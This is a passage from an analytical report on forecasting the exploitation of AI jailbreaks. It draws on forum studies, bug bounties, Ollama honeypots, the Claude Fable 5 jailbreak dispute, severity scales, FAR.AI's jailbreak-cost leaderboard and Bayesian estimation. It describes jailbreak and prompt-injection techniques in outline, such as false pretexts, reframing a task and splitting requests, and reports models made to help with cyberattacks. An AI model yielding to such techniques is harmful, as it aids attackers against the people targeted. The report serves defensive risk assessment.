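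Sellers also do a busy trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots and services for getting round bans. Many buyers want a cheaper premium account because they keep reaching their usage limits. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in scams where sellers took money for access to Claude that they didn't have. Counting advertisements would therefore overstate how many accounts are for sale, and counting buyers would overstate how many people want an account for crime.

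Forum members who did benefit from AI mostly used mainstream products for ordinary tasks such as writing generic code, filling spam websites and running social media bots. Providers likewise report that many malicious users needed only plain requests. Since January 2026, members have adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, but many still complain that they can't make money from what they build. Jailbreaking remains a common topic, and the methods have become more elaborate as the companies' safeguards have improved.

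Forum evidence can miss the methods of successful criminals, who have little reason to describe them to competitors. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would advertise real improvements, and that the forums do show such evidence in areas where AI has made a difference, such as spam. This argument is persuasive for the amateur and semi-professional scene they studied, but much weaker for state-backed groups and organised gangs, which don't need the forums to find customers or tools.

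The way researchers search the forums also affects what they find. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted programming and compared them with random samples. The model's selection alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because almost all of it was a rare kind of discussion. A security company that searches forums for the word "jailbreak" and reports a rise has the same problem unless it also reports the total number of posts.

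### What bug bounties reward

Bug bounty programmes pay researchers for reporting flaws, so the submissions reflect what the programmes' rules reward. Under 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, a jailbreak qualifies for a reward if it passes a standard test. In the five current tests, the model has to give information on one of two illegal drugs, a nerve agent or anthrax, or reproduce a passage from a Harry Potter novel. To pass, an answer has to score at least 70%, or 80% for the novel. None of the tests involves fraud, phishing or malware, which make up much of the misuse that providers have disclosed.

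0DIN also requires that the technique work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it considers those models too permissive. This rule makes sense for a programme that wants to pay for new discoveries, but it excludes jailbreaks that work only on the most permissive models, which attackers may well prefer.

The scoring formula has a similar effect. A jailbreak that works for only one subject can score at most 7 out of 10, even if it works on every model and produces perfect answers. A criminal who wants only ransomware code would find a jailbreak limited to that subject as useful as a universal one.

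Bounty submissions may rise because of higher rewards or a new test, without any change in what criminals want. Bounty reports are more useful as evidence of how easily people find a technique. If four researchers independently report the same technique within a month, an attacker who looks for it will probably find it too.

### What decoy servers record

Honeypots, the decoy machines that also supply some of EPSS's data, record what strangers do rather than what they say. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates a server running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no password protection by default, and the search engine Shodan lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can reach. The researchers ran four decoys from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and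 two on a university network, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

In nearly 80% of the interactions, the client only asked which models or software version the server had. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of interested people. Almost all of the 56,063 requests for a model to do something came through the two functions that answer prompts. They break down as follows.

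| Content of the prompt | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 31,703 | 57% |
| Repeating or reversing a piece of text | 7,223 | 13% |
| Random strings and other short probes | 7,186 | 13% |
| Questions about the model or system | 4,148 | 7% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 4% |
| Harmful content, such as drug recipes | 19 | 0.03% |

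The remaining 1% includes 138 attempts to make the model reveal earlier messages. Most of the prompts in the table look like automated checks of whether a real model is answering.

Attackers did try to exploit the server itself. Some requests tried to read password and key files, others tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and 27 tried to plant a message asking for a bitcoin donation. Under EPSS's rule that any attempt counts, the probability of exploitation for an exposed Ollama server would be close to 100% in any month, but the same data would support only a very low estimate for the misuse that jailbreaks make possible.

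The count of 19 harmful prompts does not necessarily mean a lack of interest. The decoys had no model behind them, so a visitor who tested one with a sum could often tell that something was wrong and leave. The two decoys that could answer simple sums and repeat text on request received 1,820 chat requests, compared with 1,021 for the two that always gave fixed replies. The difference could have other causes, but it suggests that a more convincing decoy would record more of what visitors want.

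The other reason is that visitors to an open server don't need a jailbreak if they can install a model that never refuses. Of the roughly 1,500 download requests that named a recognisable model, 501 were for "abliterated" models, altered to remove their refusals. All the download requests, including thousands of test probes, came from 45 addresses, so this may be the preference of a handful of people.

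Elzer and colleagues cite another recent decoy, HIVE-AI, which imitated five AI services at one site and recorded 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. That is about 830 a day, close to the average of 870 for each of their own decoys. Their decoys varied widely, from about 240 requests a day for the quietest, on the university network, to about 1,860 for the busiest, in the cloud. An analyst who wants to track a trend has to keep the decoys in the same place and not change how they respond.

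Researchers can also look for attacks that people have planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines hidden instructions for AI models on public web pages. When the researchers tested such instructions, they worked in 5 of 800 trials on closed models (0.6%) and 50 of 1,200 trials on small models (4.2%). Planting instructions on a live page is closer to a real attack than posting a prompt on a forum, although it may still be a joke or an experiment.

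### Is a public post an early warning?

For software flaws, published exploit code is among the most informative inputs to EPSS, even though attackers leave much of that code unused. A posted jailbreak looks like the natural equivalent for AI models. It lets others copy and paste a solution that took someone hours or weeks to find, and it may work on several companies' models. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded more than 90% of the time on four other models. Clusters of prompts took an average of 23 days to spread from Reddit or Discord to websites, which could give a provider about three weeks' notice before a technique reached a wider public.

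But the provider can also learn of a jailbreak from a post, and it can respond far faster than software companies can get a fix installed. If forum members are right that jailbreaks now last a week at most, many posts will describe techniques that barely work by the time a new reader tries them.

People who plan serious misuse have a reason not to post at all. Members of one Discord group asked others to keep their prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In such a case, a forecaster who waits for a public post will raise the estimate too late, after months of private use.

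Shen and colleagues measured whether posted prompts work, Piet and colleagues simulated their popularity, and Hughes and colleagues read what forum members wrote about them. None of these studies tests whether posting is followed by more abuse, and none could match a posted prompt to the accounts that later used it. Until someone does, a single post by a one-time user should hardly change an estimate of exploitation likelihood. A technique that spreads across several platforms, keeps working after the provider's updates and comes up among people who discuss fraud deserves a higher estimate, but how much higher is a matter of judgement.

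A provider could use its own logs to run the missing test of whether publishing a technique increases its malicious use. It would record when each technique family first appeared in public, count the accounts it banned for malicious use of that family before and after that date, and compare the result with families that its own testers found but nobody posted.

The main danger in such a test is that posting makes misuse easier to detect as well as easier to commit. Suppose criminals use 20% of all technique families, whether or not anyone has posted them. The provider builds classifiers for the posted families, so it detects misuse in 80% of the posted families that criminals use but only 20% of the unposted ones. It then records misuse in 16% of posted families and 4% of unposted ones, and posting appears to quadruple the risk although it has no effect. To avoid this, the provider would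 have to build equally good classifiers for both groups and run them over the same stored conversations, including those from before the first post.

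## When a rating measures ease of attack instead of attacker interest

Nobody has measured how much posting a jailbreak publicly raises the chance of abuse, so a developer has to rate a jailbreak report by what its own staff can test, mainly how well the technique works and how easily others could repeat it. In 2026, AI companies began to draw up common scales for these ratings after Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was.

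### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a safeguarded version of Mythos, a class of Anthropic models known for finding and exploiting weaknesses in code. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* (2026), the Amazon researchers whose report led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 got past its safeguards by presenting a security exercise as ordinary programming work. The US government then imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos, and users went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

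Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same request. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged that it knew little about the specifics and that Anthropic had tested only a handful of models.

Officials saw a threat to national security. Techzine also mentions a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems in hours instead of weeks. An official who believed that would worry less about the flaws Amazon's researchers had found than about what the same wording might get the model to do against a harder target. Anthropic's comparison can't settle that worry, because it suggests only that weaker models do as well on the tasks Anthropic ran, and Fable 5 might still have beaten them on others.

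To resolve the disagreement, the two sides would have had to test the technique on harder problems and agree beforehand how large an advantage over other models counts as dangerous. They had no common scale for this. Anthropic wrote after the model's return that there was "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Techzine reports that OpenAI, seemingly alarmed by the Fable 5 case, held back its GPT-5.6 models from the public and released them in stages.

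Both sides were arguing about what an attacker could obtain, not whether any attacker would have bothered. That depends on what else was available to the attacker and at what price.

### How the new scales handle likelihood

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity cooperation programme. Resilient Cyber describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

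In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Comments are open until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The framework rates severity by capability gain and capability scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

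| What the assessor rates | Anthropic's draft scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak adds to existing tools | Capability gain, up to 4 points; a zero ends the scoring at CJS-0 | Capability gain, 0 to 3; sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
| How many kinds of task it covers | Breadth; 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope, 0 to 3; a 3 requires at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
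| How little skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization, for someone who already has the technique | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3; a 3 means a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| How easily an attacker can get it | Discoverability; full score if public | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3; a 3 means anyone can look it up |

Both scales add up the scores. On Anthropic's scale the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise for reasons such as the lack of a quick fix but may never lower. Confirmed use by attackers is not one of the four axes. Anthropic's list of reasons to raise the level doesn't mention it either, but the list is open-ended, so assessors could still count it as one. The Forum's four factors, as Tom's Hardware and Kumari (2026) in *Explained* describe them, also leave it out. By contrast, CVSS version 4 lets an analyst record that attackers have been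 using a flaw, and the score changes accordingly.

The Forum's likelihood half therefore measures how easy an attack is. It runs from 0 to 6, but a 6 doesn't correspond to any probability, because the score doesn't specify an event, a period or a group of users. To check after a year whether jailbreaks with a 6 were exploited more often than jailbreaks with a 2, somebody would first have to decide what counts as exploitation. The 2025 paper *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* makes a related criticism of capability tests. Risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it occurs and what its consequences are, and a capability test covers only part of the estimate of how often. A test of how easily a jailbreak works covers another part, but neither test measures how many people would want to use the jailbreak.

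Discoverability can also be hard to score. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but allows a zero for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The Amazon jailbreak seems to fit both descriptions. The researchers reported it to the people responsible, but if it only required describing the work differently, other users could have found it by accident.

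A jailbreak that is easy to find can also be blocked sooner, because providers can read the same public posts as everyone else. In an invented example, attackers use a public jailbreak at a rate of 0.05 times a day until the provider blocks it after five days. The chance of at least one malicious use is about 22%. For a secret jailbreak that attackers use at a fifth of that rate but that stays open for 90 days, the chance is about 59%. Anthropic's draft accounts for this only through the optional increase for jailbreaks that have no quick fix.

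Older scoring systems handle likelihood no better. 0DIN uses its score to triage submissions, according to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), and the part of the score closest to attacker interest is the share of vendors affected. A technique that works on many vendors' models is likely to keep working on the others after one vendor fixes it. But an attacker needs only one model that the technique works on, so the fifth vendor adds much less to the attacker's options than the first.

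The four CVSS questions about ease of attack do little to distinguish one jailbreak from another. Nearly every jailbreak of a public chatbot works over the internet, needs at most an ordinary account and involves no victim at that stage, so only the question about complexity separates them. Frameworks that borrow CVSS scores from similar software flaws have the same problem.

### Why an attacker may choose another model

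An attacker who wants help with a break-in can choose among several models, so the difficulty of jailbreaking one matters only in comparison with the others. The non-profit FAR.AI measured this difficulty in dollars for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

FAR.AI's researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software that combines them. They tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these fields. They used the results to estimate how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

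The company's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives the figures:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

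Finding a jailbreak for cyber requests alone cost $24 on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI cautions that it deliberately left out some attacks, and that the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. It found none on two models, but that doesn't mean none exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

The effect on attackers depends on how much better the strict model is for their purpose. Suppose a jailbroken Grok 4.5 would help a criminal earn $5,000 and a jailbroken Fable 5 would help the same person earn $6,000 (both numbers invented). After paying to find the jailbreak, the criminal would make $4,942 with Grok and lose at least $8,200 with Fable, so they would choose Grok. A spy agency that valued the same two results at $500,000 and $600,000 would do better with Fable as long as the search cost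 less than about $100,000.

A jailbreak on a strict model can be worthless to nearly all criminals but attractive to a few wealthy organisations. A score for ease of discovery is the same for all of them, and it would change as soon as somebody shared the technique. If 1,000 people split a cost of $14,200, each pays $14.20, which is less than the cost of finding a new jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

Even $58 is more than many attackers have to pay, since they can download an open-weight model with its refusals already removed, as some visitors to the decoy Ollama servers tried to do. Attackers who need only one answer, rather than a jailbreak that works across a whole field, can often get it with a false pretext. FAR.AI's figures overstate the cost for these attackers, who choose between a free but weaker model and a stronger one that takes some effort.

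FAR.AI expects that an attacker who is refused by one model will try several others. In journalist Will Knight's newsletter, Harvard computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. In two of the biological cases Anthropic has published, users turned to more permissive models when safeguards got in their way.

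These cases are few, and attackers also have reasons to keep using the same model. They may already have a paid account, a working set of tools or a long conversation that contains the details of their project. Some of the groups that Anthropic banned kept rewording or splitting their requests after refusals instead of leaving. Substitution therefore lowers the likelihood that attackers will exploit a hard jailbreak, but an analyst who assumes that everyone moves to the model that is easiest to misuse will underestimate that likelihood.

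Both new scales account for attackers' alternatives by rating capability gain, meaning how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks or ask a model with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better attack than the ones for sale. Assessors would have to decide whether a rival's model counts as an existing tool if attackers need a $58 jailbreak to use it. If it does, one developer's weak safeguards lower the rating of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. The lower rating is right for a forecast, because attackers do have the option of using the rival's model. But it would also let developers use their rivals' weak safeguards as an excuse for not fixing their own.

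### The argument for rating ease

There are good arguments for these scales, since if two jailbreaks offer the same thing, more people will use the easier one. The twelve coded misuse cases fit this. In seven of them, including the espionage campaign GTG-1002, the actors relied on simple methods such as a false pretext. These reports describe state groups using easy methods and give little support to the idea that a patient state actor would prefer a difficult jailbreak. However, skilled groups may also have used difficult ones without getting caught.

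But the reports include only methods that somebody used and omit the easy ones that no attacker wanted. They can therefore show that exploited methods tend to be easy, but they reveal little about how likely attackers are to use an easy jailbreak. FAR.AI found 697 universal jailbreaks on two models at low cost. Nobody knows how many of these or similar jailbreaks criminals have used.

Software data cover flaws both with and without recorded attacks. In the test of EPSS version 3, flaws that attackers could exploit without an account on the system made up 88% of the flaws with recorded attacks in the following month, so attackers preferred them. But only 5.1% of these flaws had a recorded attack, compared with 4.2% of all flaws. A test limited to exploited flaws would have made this measure of ease look like an excellent predictor. Jailbreaks may behave differently, since trying one takes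 less effort than building an exploit, but anyone who presents an ease score as a likelihood needs to show that it predicts attacks.

Measuring capability gain partly answers the objection that a rating measures ease of attack instead of attacker interest. People have little reason to use a jailbreak that gives them nothing beyond their current tools, so a measure of gain is also a measure of interest. The Forum's framework puts capability gain in its severity half, but it still affects the final rating. Anthropic also compares the jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the score changes as attackers' alternatives change.

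The weakness is that each scale defines gain in terms of cyberattacks, and Anthropic's is based on whether the output would help experts or only novices. Many attackers want something else. The laboratories that tried to copy Claude wanted its hidden reasoning, and a jailbreak that reveals this reasoning doesn't help anyone break into a computer. The purpose-built jailbreak in GTG-16005 would therefore have zero gain on the CJS scale. That isn't an error, because the scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, just as Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless malware is involved. But a CJS-0 rating doesn't mean that nobody will use a jailbreak, since this one was used in millions of exchanges.

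Ease of discovery was also a poor predictor of exploitation in the copying campaigns. The Forum's scale gives a jailbreak a discovery score at or near zero if finding it takes heavy spending, yet the laboratory that tried more than 12,000 techniques used the working ones immediately. Ranking these jailbreaks by ease would have put them near the bottom of the list, while asking who would pay for the model's reasoning would have put them near the top.

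Attackers can also be interested in a jailbreak that adds little to their capabilities. Members of criminal forums use mainstream chatbots to write ordinary code and run social media bots because it saves time, although other tools could do the same. A jailbreak that merely makes such work more convenient may attract many users and still get a very low score for capability gain. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum says a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that the developer should deal with it through its normal policies. This is a sensible way to set priorities for emergency fixes. But the score is a judgement about how much extra harm the jailbreak could do, so a low score doesn't mean the jailbreak is unlikely to be used.

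The last argument for rating ease of attack is that no better data exists. An assessor can test on the day of the report whether a novice could use a technique, but can only guess at attacker interest, and a developer under pressure could guess low to avoid an expensive fix. This is the strongest reason to keep ease in the ratings and to prevent assessors from lowering scores at their discretion. It is a weaker reason to leave interest out, because the developer can record its guess beside the score, where others can challenge it.

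### Two invented jailbreaks

The two jailbreaks in this example are invented, and so are all their numbers. Jailbreak A is a well-known trick that gets a chatbot to write malware for a ticket machine that manufacturers stopped making years ago. A free toolkit does almost the same. Jailbreak B takes weeks of expert work for each use and gets a leading model to search one type of network device for unknown flaws at full strength. No other available tool comes close. On the Forum's four factors, an assessor might score them like this:

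| Factor (0 to 3) | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 1 |
| Likelihood half | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

A has the higher total score and the highest possible score in the likelihood half. The real framework also uses capability gain as a floor and a ceiling, which could narrow or reverse the gap in the final rating but would not change the likelihood half.

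To estimate attacker interest directly, an analyst first identifies who might want the result. The analyst then judges whether each of them could obtain the technique and use it within a set period, here 90 days, and whether they would prefer it to their alternatives.

| Estimate for 90 days | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors who want the result | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that each can obtain and use the technique | 90% | 20% |
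| Chance that one who can use it prefers it to the alternatives | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that each actor uses it | 0.9% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one actor uses it | about 9% | about 41% |

The fourth row multiplies the two rows above it. The last row is 1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰ for A and 1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ for B, which assumes that the actors decide independently. B is now more than four times as likely to be exploited as A, although its likelihood score is 1 out of 6 and A's is 6.

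The reversal depends mostly on the assumption that only 1% of the people who could use jailbreak A would prefer it to the free toolkit. If about 6% preferred it, or if about 60 people wanted the result instead of ten, the two jailbreaks would be about equally likely to be exploited. When a jailbreak helps with something popular, such as phishing, thousands of people may be interested, and the easier jailbreak will usually be more likely to be exploited. Ease is a reasonable guide only when two jailbreaks appeal to the same group of people, and an assessor can't tell from the score whether they do.

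### Adding scores and multiplying probabilities

For an attack to happen, somebody has to want the result, obtain the technique, manage to use it and prefer it to the alternatives. If any of these is nearly impossible, the attack is unlikely, however easy the others are. Multiplying probabilities captures this, but adding scores doesn't, because a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. Jailbreak A gets six of its eight points for being easy, and it would keep them even if nobody owned that ticket machine any more.

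On Anthropic's scale, scoring ends if a jailbreak adds no gain. This is a crude way of multiplying the rest of the score by zero if there is no gain and by one if there is any. A public, broad and easy jailbreak therefore gets the lowest rating if the assessor finds no gain, but may get a high one if the assessor finds a slight gain. In the Fable 5 case, the whole rating would have depended on whether a few weaker models did as well as Fable or almost as well.

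Adding CJS levels is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them if the levels are logarithmic and a point stands for the same factor on every axis. For example, if every point stood for a tenfold increase, a score of 2 plus a score of 3 would mean 100 × 1,000. Nobody has measured whether the factor is the same on every axis. Even if it is, the product would still leave out attacker interest, because the sum has no axis for it.

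Multiplying the scores themselves would be worse. Jailbreak A would get 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, and jailbreak B would get 3 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 because it scores zero for ease of deployment. That zero means the technique needs a highly skilled person, and some organisations employ such people. An assessor has to replace the scores with probabilities before multiplying.

Adding the factors can still be the right choice. A developer may want to avoid overlooking a serious case because one factor is low or was guessed too low. Guru and colleagues had the same aim with their risk scores for banned accounts. The developer could use the sum to decide which reports an expert reads first, then estimate attacker interest for those near the top and for any that rank low only because the flaw is hard to use.

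The Forum could use the comment period to make three small improvements. It could rename the likelihood half "ease of attack", so that an insurer or a government office doesn't mistake a 6 for a high probability. It could add a field for confirmed malicious use, with the date and the source, like the one in version 4 of CVSS. It could also ask assessors to name the kind of attacker who would want the result and the best alternative that person has today. None of these fields would need a number, and after a year or two someone could use the entries to test whether easy jailbreaks attract more attackers than hard ones.

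## Computing an estimate from few cases

A developer that wants a probability of exploitation, not just a score for ease of attack, has to estimate it from a handful of known cases and a good deal of judgement. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher privately tells a provider about a family of techniques that gets Model A to write working code for breaking into a certain kind of business software. The provider can block the techniques today with an emergency change that will also stop many harmless programming requests, or it can wait 90 days for a more precise classifier in a routine update. To decide, it needs the probability that at least one person will use one of these techniques maliciously in those 90 days if the safeguards stay as they are.

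### The starting rate

The analyst first needs a reference class, the set of past flaws whose exploitation rate serves as the starting estimate for a new one. Suppose 40 earlier techniques unlocked similar capabilities and stayed open for at least 90 days, and published reports show malicious use of 3 of them in that time. The raw rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. One case more or fewer would have made it 10% or 5%, so the analyst needs a range as well as a rate.

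Bayesian statistics gives both. The analyst describes what they believed about the rate before counting (the prior) and updates it with the counts. A convenient prior for a rate is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which behaves like a record of a imaginary abused techniques and b imaginary unabused ones. Updating means adding the real counts. After s abused techniques out of n, the distribution is

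Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with an average of (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The Beta(1, 1) prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After observing 3 abused techniques out of 40, it becomes Beta(4, 38), which has a mean of 4/42, or 9.5%. The true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 3% and 20%.

An analyst who doubts that 90% is as plausible as 5% before seeing any cases can use a more informative prior. Beta(1, 19) has an average of 5%, the share of software vulnerabilities with observed exploitation in the study that Mell and Spring cite. The updated average is 6.7%, with a range of 2% to 14%. The software figure is a weak guide to jailbreaks and isn't a rate per 90 days, but the prior has limited influence because it counts as 20 imaginary cases beside 40 real ones. With only five real cases, the prior would largely determine the estimate, and the analyst should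 say so.

If none of the 40 techniques had a known case, the flat prior would give an average of 2.4% and a 95% upper bound of 7%. Dividing 3 by the number of techniques approximates the bound, giving 7.5% here. The bound is high because luck alone can produce a record with no cases. If the true rate were 5%, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no cases among 40 techniques.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the choice of prior. Suppose 10 of the 40 techniques helped with fraud and account for 2 of the 3 known cases. With the flat prior, the average rate is 25% for the fraud techniques and about 6% for the other 30. An analyst who picks the class after seeing the results can choose whichever one gives the estimate they want, so they should write down what counts as comparable before looking up the cases.

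### Correcting for cases that nobody reports

The 3 known cases are published ones, and providers miss some abuse and publish only part of what they find. If nobody reports abuse that didn't happen, then

reported rate = true rate × reporting probability

The analyst can therefore divide the reported rate by the reporting probability. The intervals below start from a flat prior on the true rate.

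| Reporting probability | True rate implied by 3 in 40 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
| 50% | 15% | 5% to 40% |
| 10% | 75% | 23% to 98% |

The same three cases are compatible with a technique that attackers will probably ignore and with one they will almost certainly use. Counting more published cases won't settle which, because the missing information is about the unpublished ones. That information has to come from another source, such as a comparison of two independent records of the same abuse. Under the formula, a reporting probability of 5% would imply an impossible true rate of 150%, so either the reporting probability is higher or chance produced more published cases than expected.

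The reporting probability here is the chance that a technique is reported at least once, rather than the chance that any single case of abuse is reported. It is higher for a technique that many criminals use than for one that a single criminal used, so applying one correction factor to all 40 techniques is only an approximation.

The same problem arises in training a predictor. The 3 techniques with known abuse are positives, but the other 37 are unlabelled, since some may have been abused without anyone finding out. If the 37 are labelled safe, the predictor learns to predict which techniques get reported rather than which get abused.

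In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to correct for this under one strong assumption. They used the method to look for protein records missing from a specialised biology database. Applied to jailbreaks, the assumption is that every abused technique has the same chance c of becoming known, whatever its features. A predictor trained to separate known cases from everything else then gives scores that are c times the true probability of abuse, so dividing by c corrects them. For example, if c is 0.5, a score of 0.08 becomes a probability of 16%.

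Elkan and Noto estimate c by setting aside some known positives during training and averaging the scores the predictor gives them. This works if the features of those positives make abuse practically certain, which they rarely would for jailbreaks. Suppose c is really 0.5 and techniques with the features of the known cases are abused 30% of the time. Their average score will be about 0.15, the analyst will use that as c, and every corrected probability will be more than three times too high. Three positives are also far too few for this method, though a provider with hundreds of investigated accounts could try it.

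An analyst who doesn't know c can still rank techniques if c is the same for all of them, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. If c differs between techniques, the order can reverse. In another invented example, 6 of 60 widely posted techniques have known abuse, compared with 2 of 60 that circulate privately.

| | Widely posted | Privately shared |
|---|---|---|
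| Reported rate | 6/60 = 10% | 2/60 = 3.3% |
| True rate if half of the abused techniques surface in both groups | 20% | 6.7% |
| True rate if half surface in the first group and a tenth in the second | 20% | 33% |

The ranking reverses if abuse of the posted techniques is more than three times as likely to be discovered than abuse of the unposted ones, which is plausible because posting a technique also makes its abuse easier to detect. An analyst who ranks techniques by known abuse therefore has to argue that the provider looked equally hard for abuse of each one.

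### A chain of conditional probabilities

The starting rate is the same for all 40 comparable techniques. To use what the provider knows about this technique, the analyst can split the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the provider's investigators believe that about 50 malicious actors on its service might want help with break-ins.

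| Step, for one actor within 90 days | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wants code for breaking into this software | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Learns of the technique, if they want the code | 30% | 15% to 60% |
| Prefers it to the alternatives, if they know it | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
| Gets working code before the update, if they prefer it | 50% | 33% to 75% |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives each actor a 0.3% probability of success. If the 50 actors decide independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰, or about 14%.

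Multiplying the four low ends and then the four high ends gives a range of 0.8% to 94% for the probability that at least one of the 50 actors succeeds, but this assumes that all four estimates are off by the largest plausible amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. The ranges in the table extend by factors of 2, 2, 3 and 1.5 on either side of the middle estimate. To combine these factors, the analyst adds the squares of their logarithms, takes the square root of the sum and converts the result back into a factor, here about 4.6. The probability for one actor then ranges from 0.07% to 1.4%, and the probability that at least one of the 50 succeeds ranges from about 3% to 50%. For less regular ranges, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the result, thousands of times.

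More than half of the spread comes from the third step, whether an actor who knows the technique would prefer it. If the provider's investigators narrowed the range for that step to a factor of 1.5, the final range would shrink to between 5% and 37%. So an hour spent comparing the technique with freely available tools would help more than an hour spent measuring how often it works.

Independence between actors can also fail. The researcher showed that the technique works on test requests, but it may not work on the messier code that criminals need, in which case it fails for everyone at once. This hardly changes the estimate for 50 actors. For 1,000 actors, assuming independence gives 95%, but if the 50% in the last row means an even chance that the technique works for everybody or nobody, the answer can't exceed 50%.

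The chain gives 14%, and the starting rate implies 15% if half of the cases surface. These estimates are close only because both sets of numbers are invented. With real numbers, a large gap would suggest an error in the reporting probability or in one of the steps. A close match would be reassuring only if the analyst had estimated the steps before seeing the starting rate.

Researchers have built larger chains of factors for AI misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), mostly from the organisation SaferAI, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success to get a distribution of annual losses. They first estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using historical records and case studies, and then estimate how each would change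 if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They divide each attack into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and estimate the probability that each tactic succeeds if the previous one did. AI systems at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The team had kept only scenarios where it expected AI to make a difference, so the results can't show that AI raises risk in most kinds of attack. The team calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

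These models also don't estimate whether anyone will use a jailbreak to get past an AI system's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Their models start where the chain for the invented report ends. A developer could therefore use a chain like the one above to estimate the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and a model like theirs to estimate the damage if that happens.

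Splitting an attack into more steps doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. As Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology, smaller steps are easier to estimate and can reveal a bottleneck, but the analyst then has to name particular routes and misses others. If experts each picture a different route, their combined estimates may not describe any possible attack. The team therefore avoids splitting a step when data already show how often the whole step succeeds. Likewise, a provider that knew how many banned users had tried a technique after learning of it should use that figure instead of guessing separately at preference and success.

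### Asking experts for the numbers

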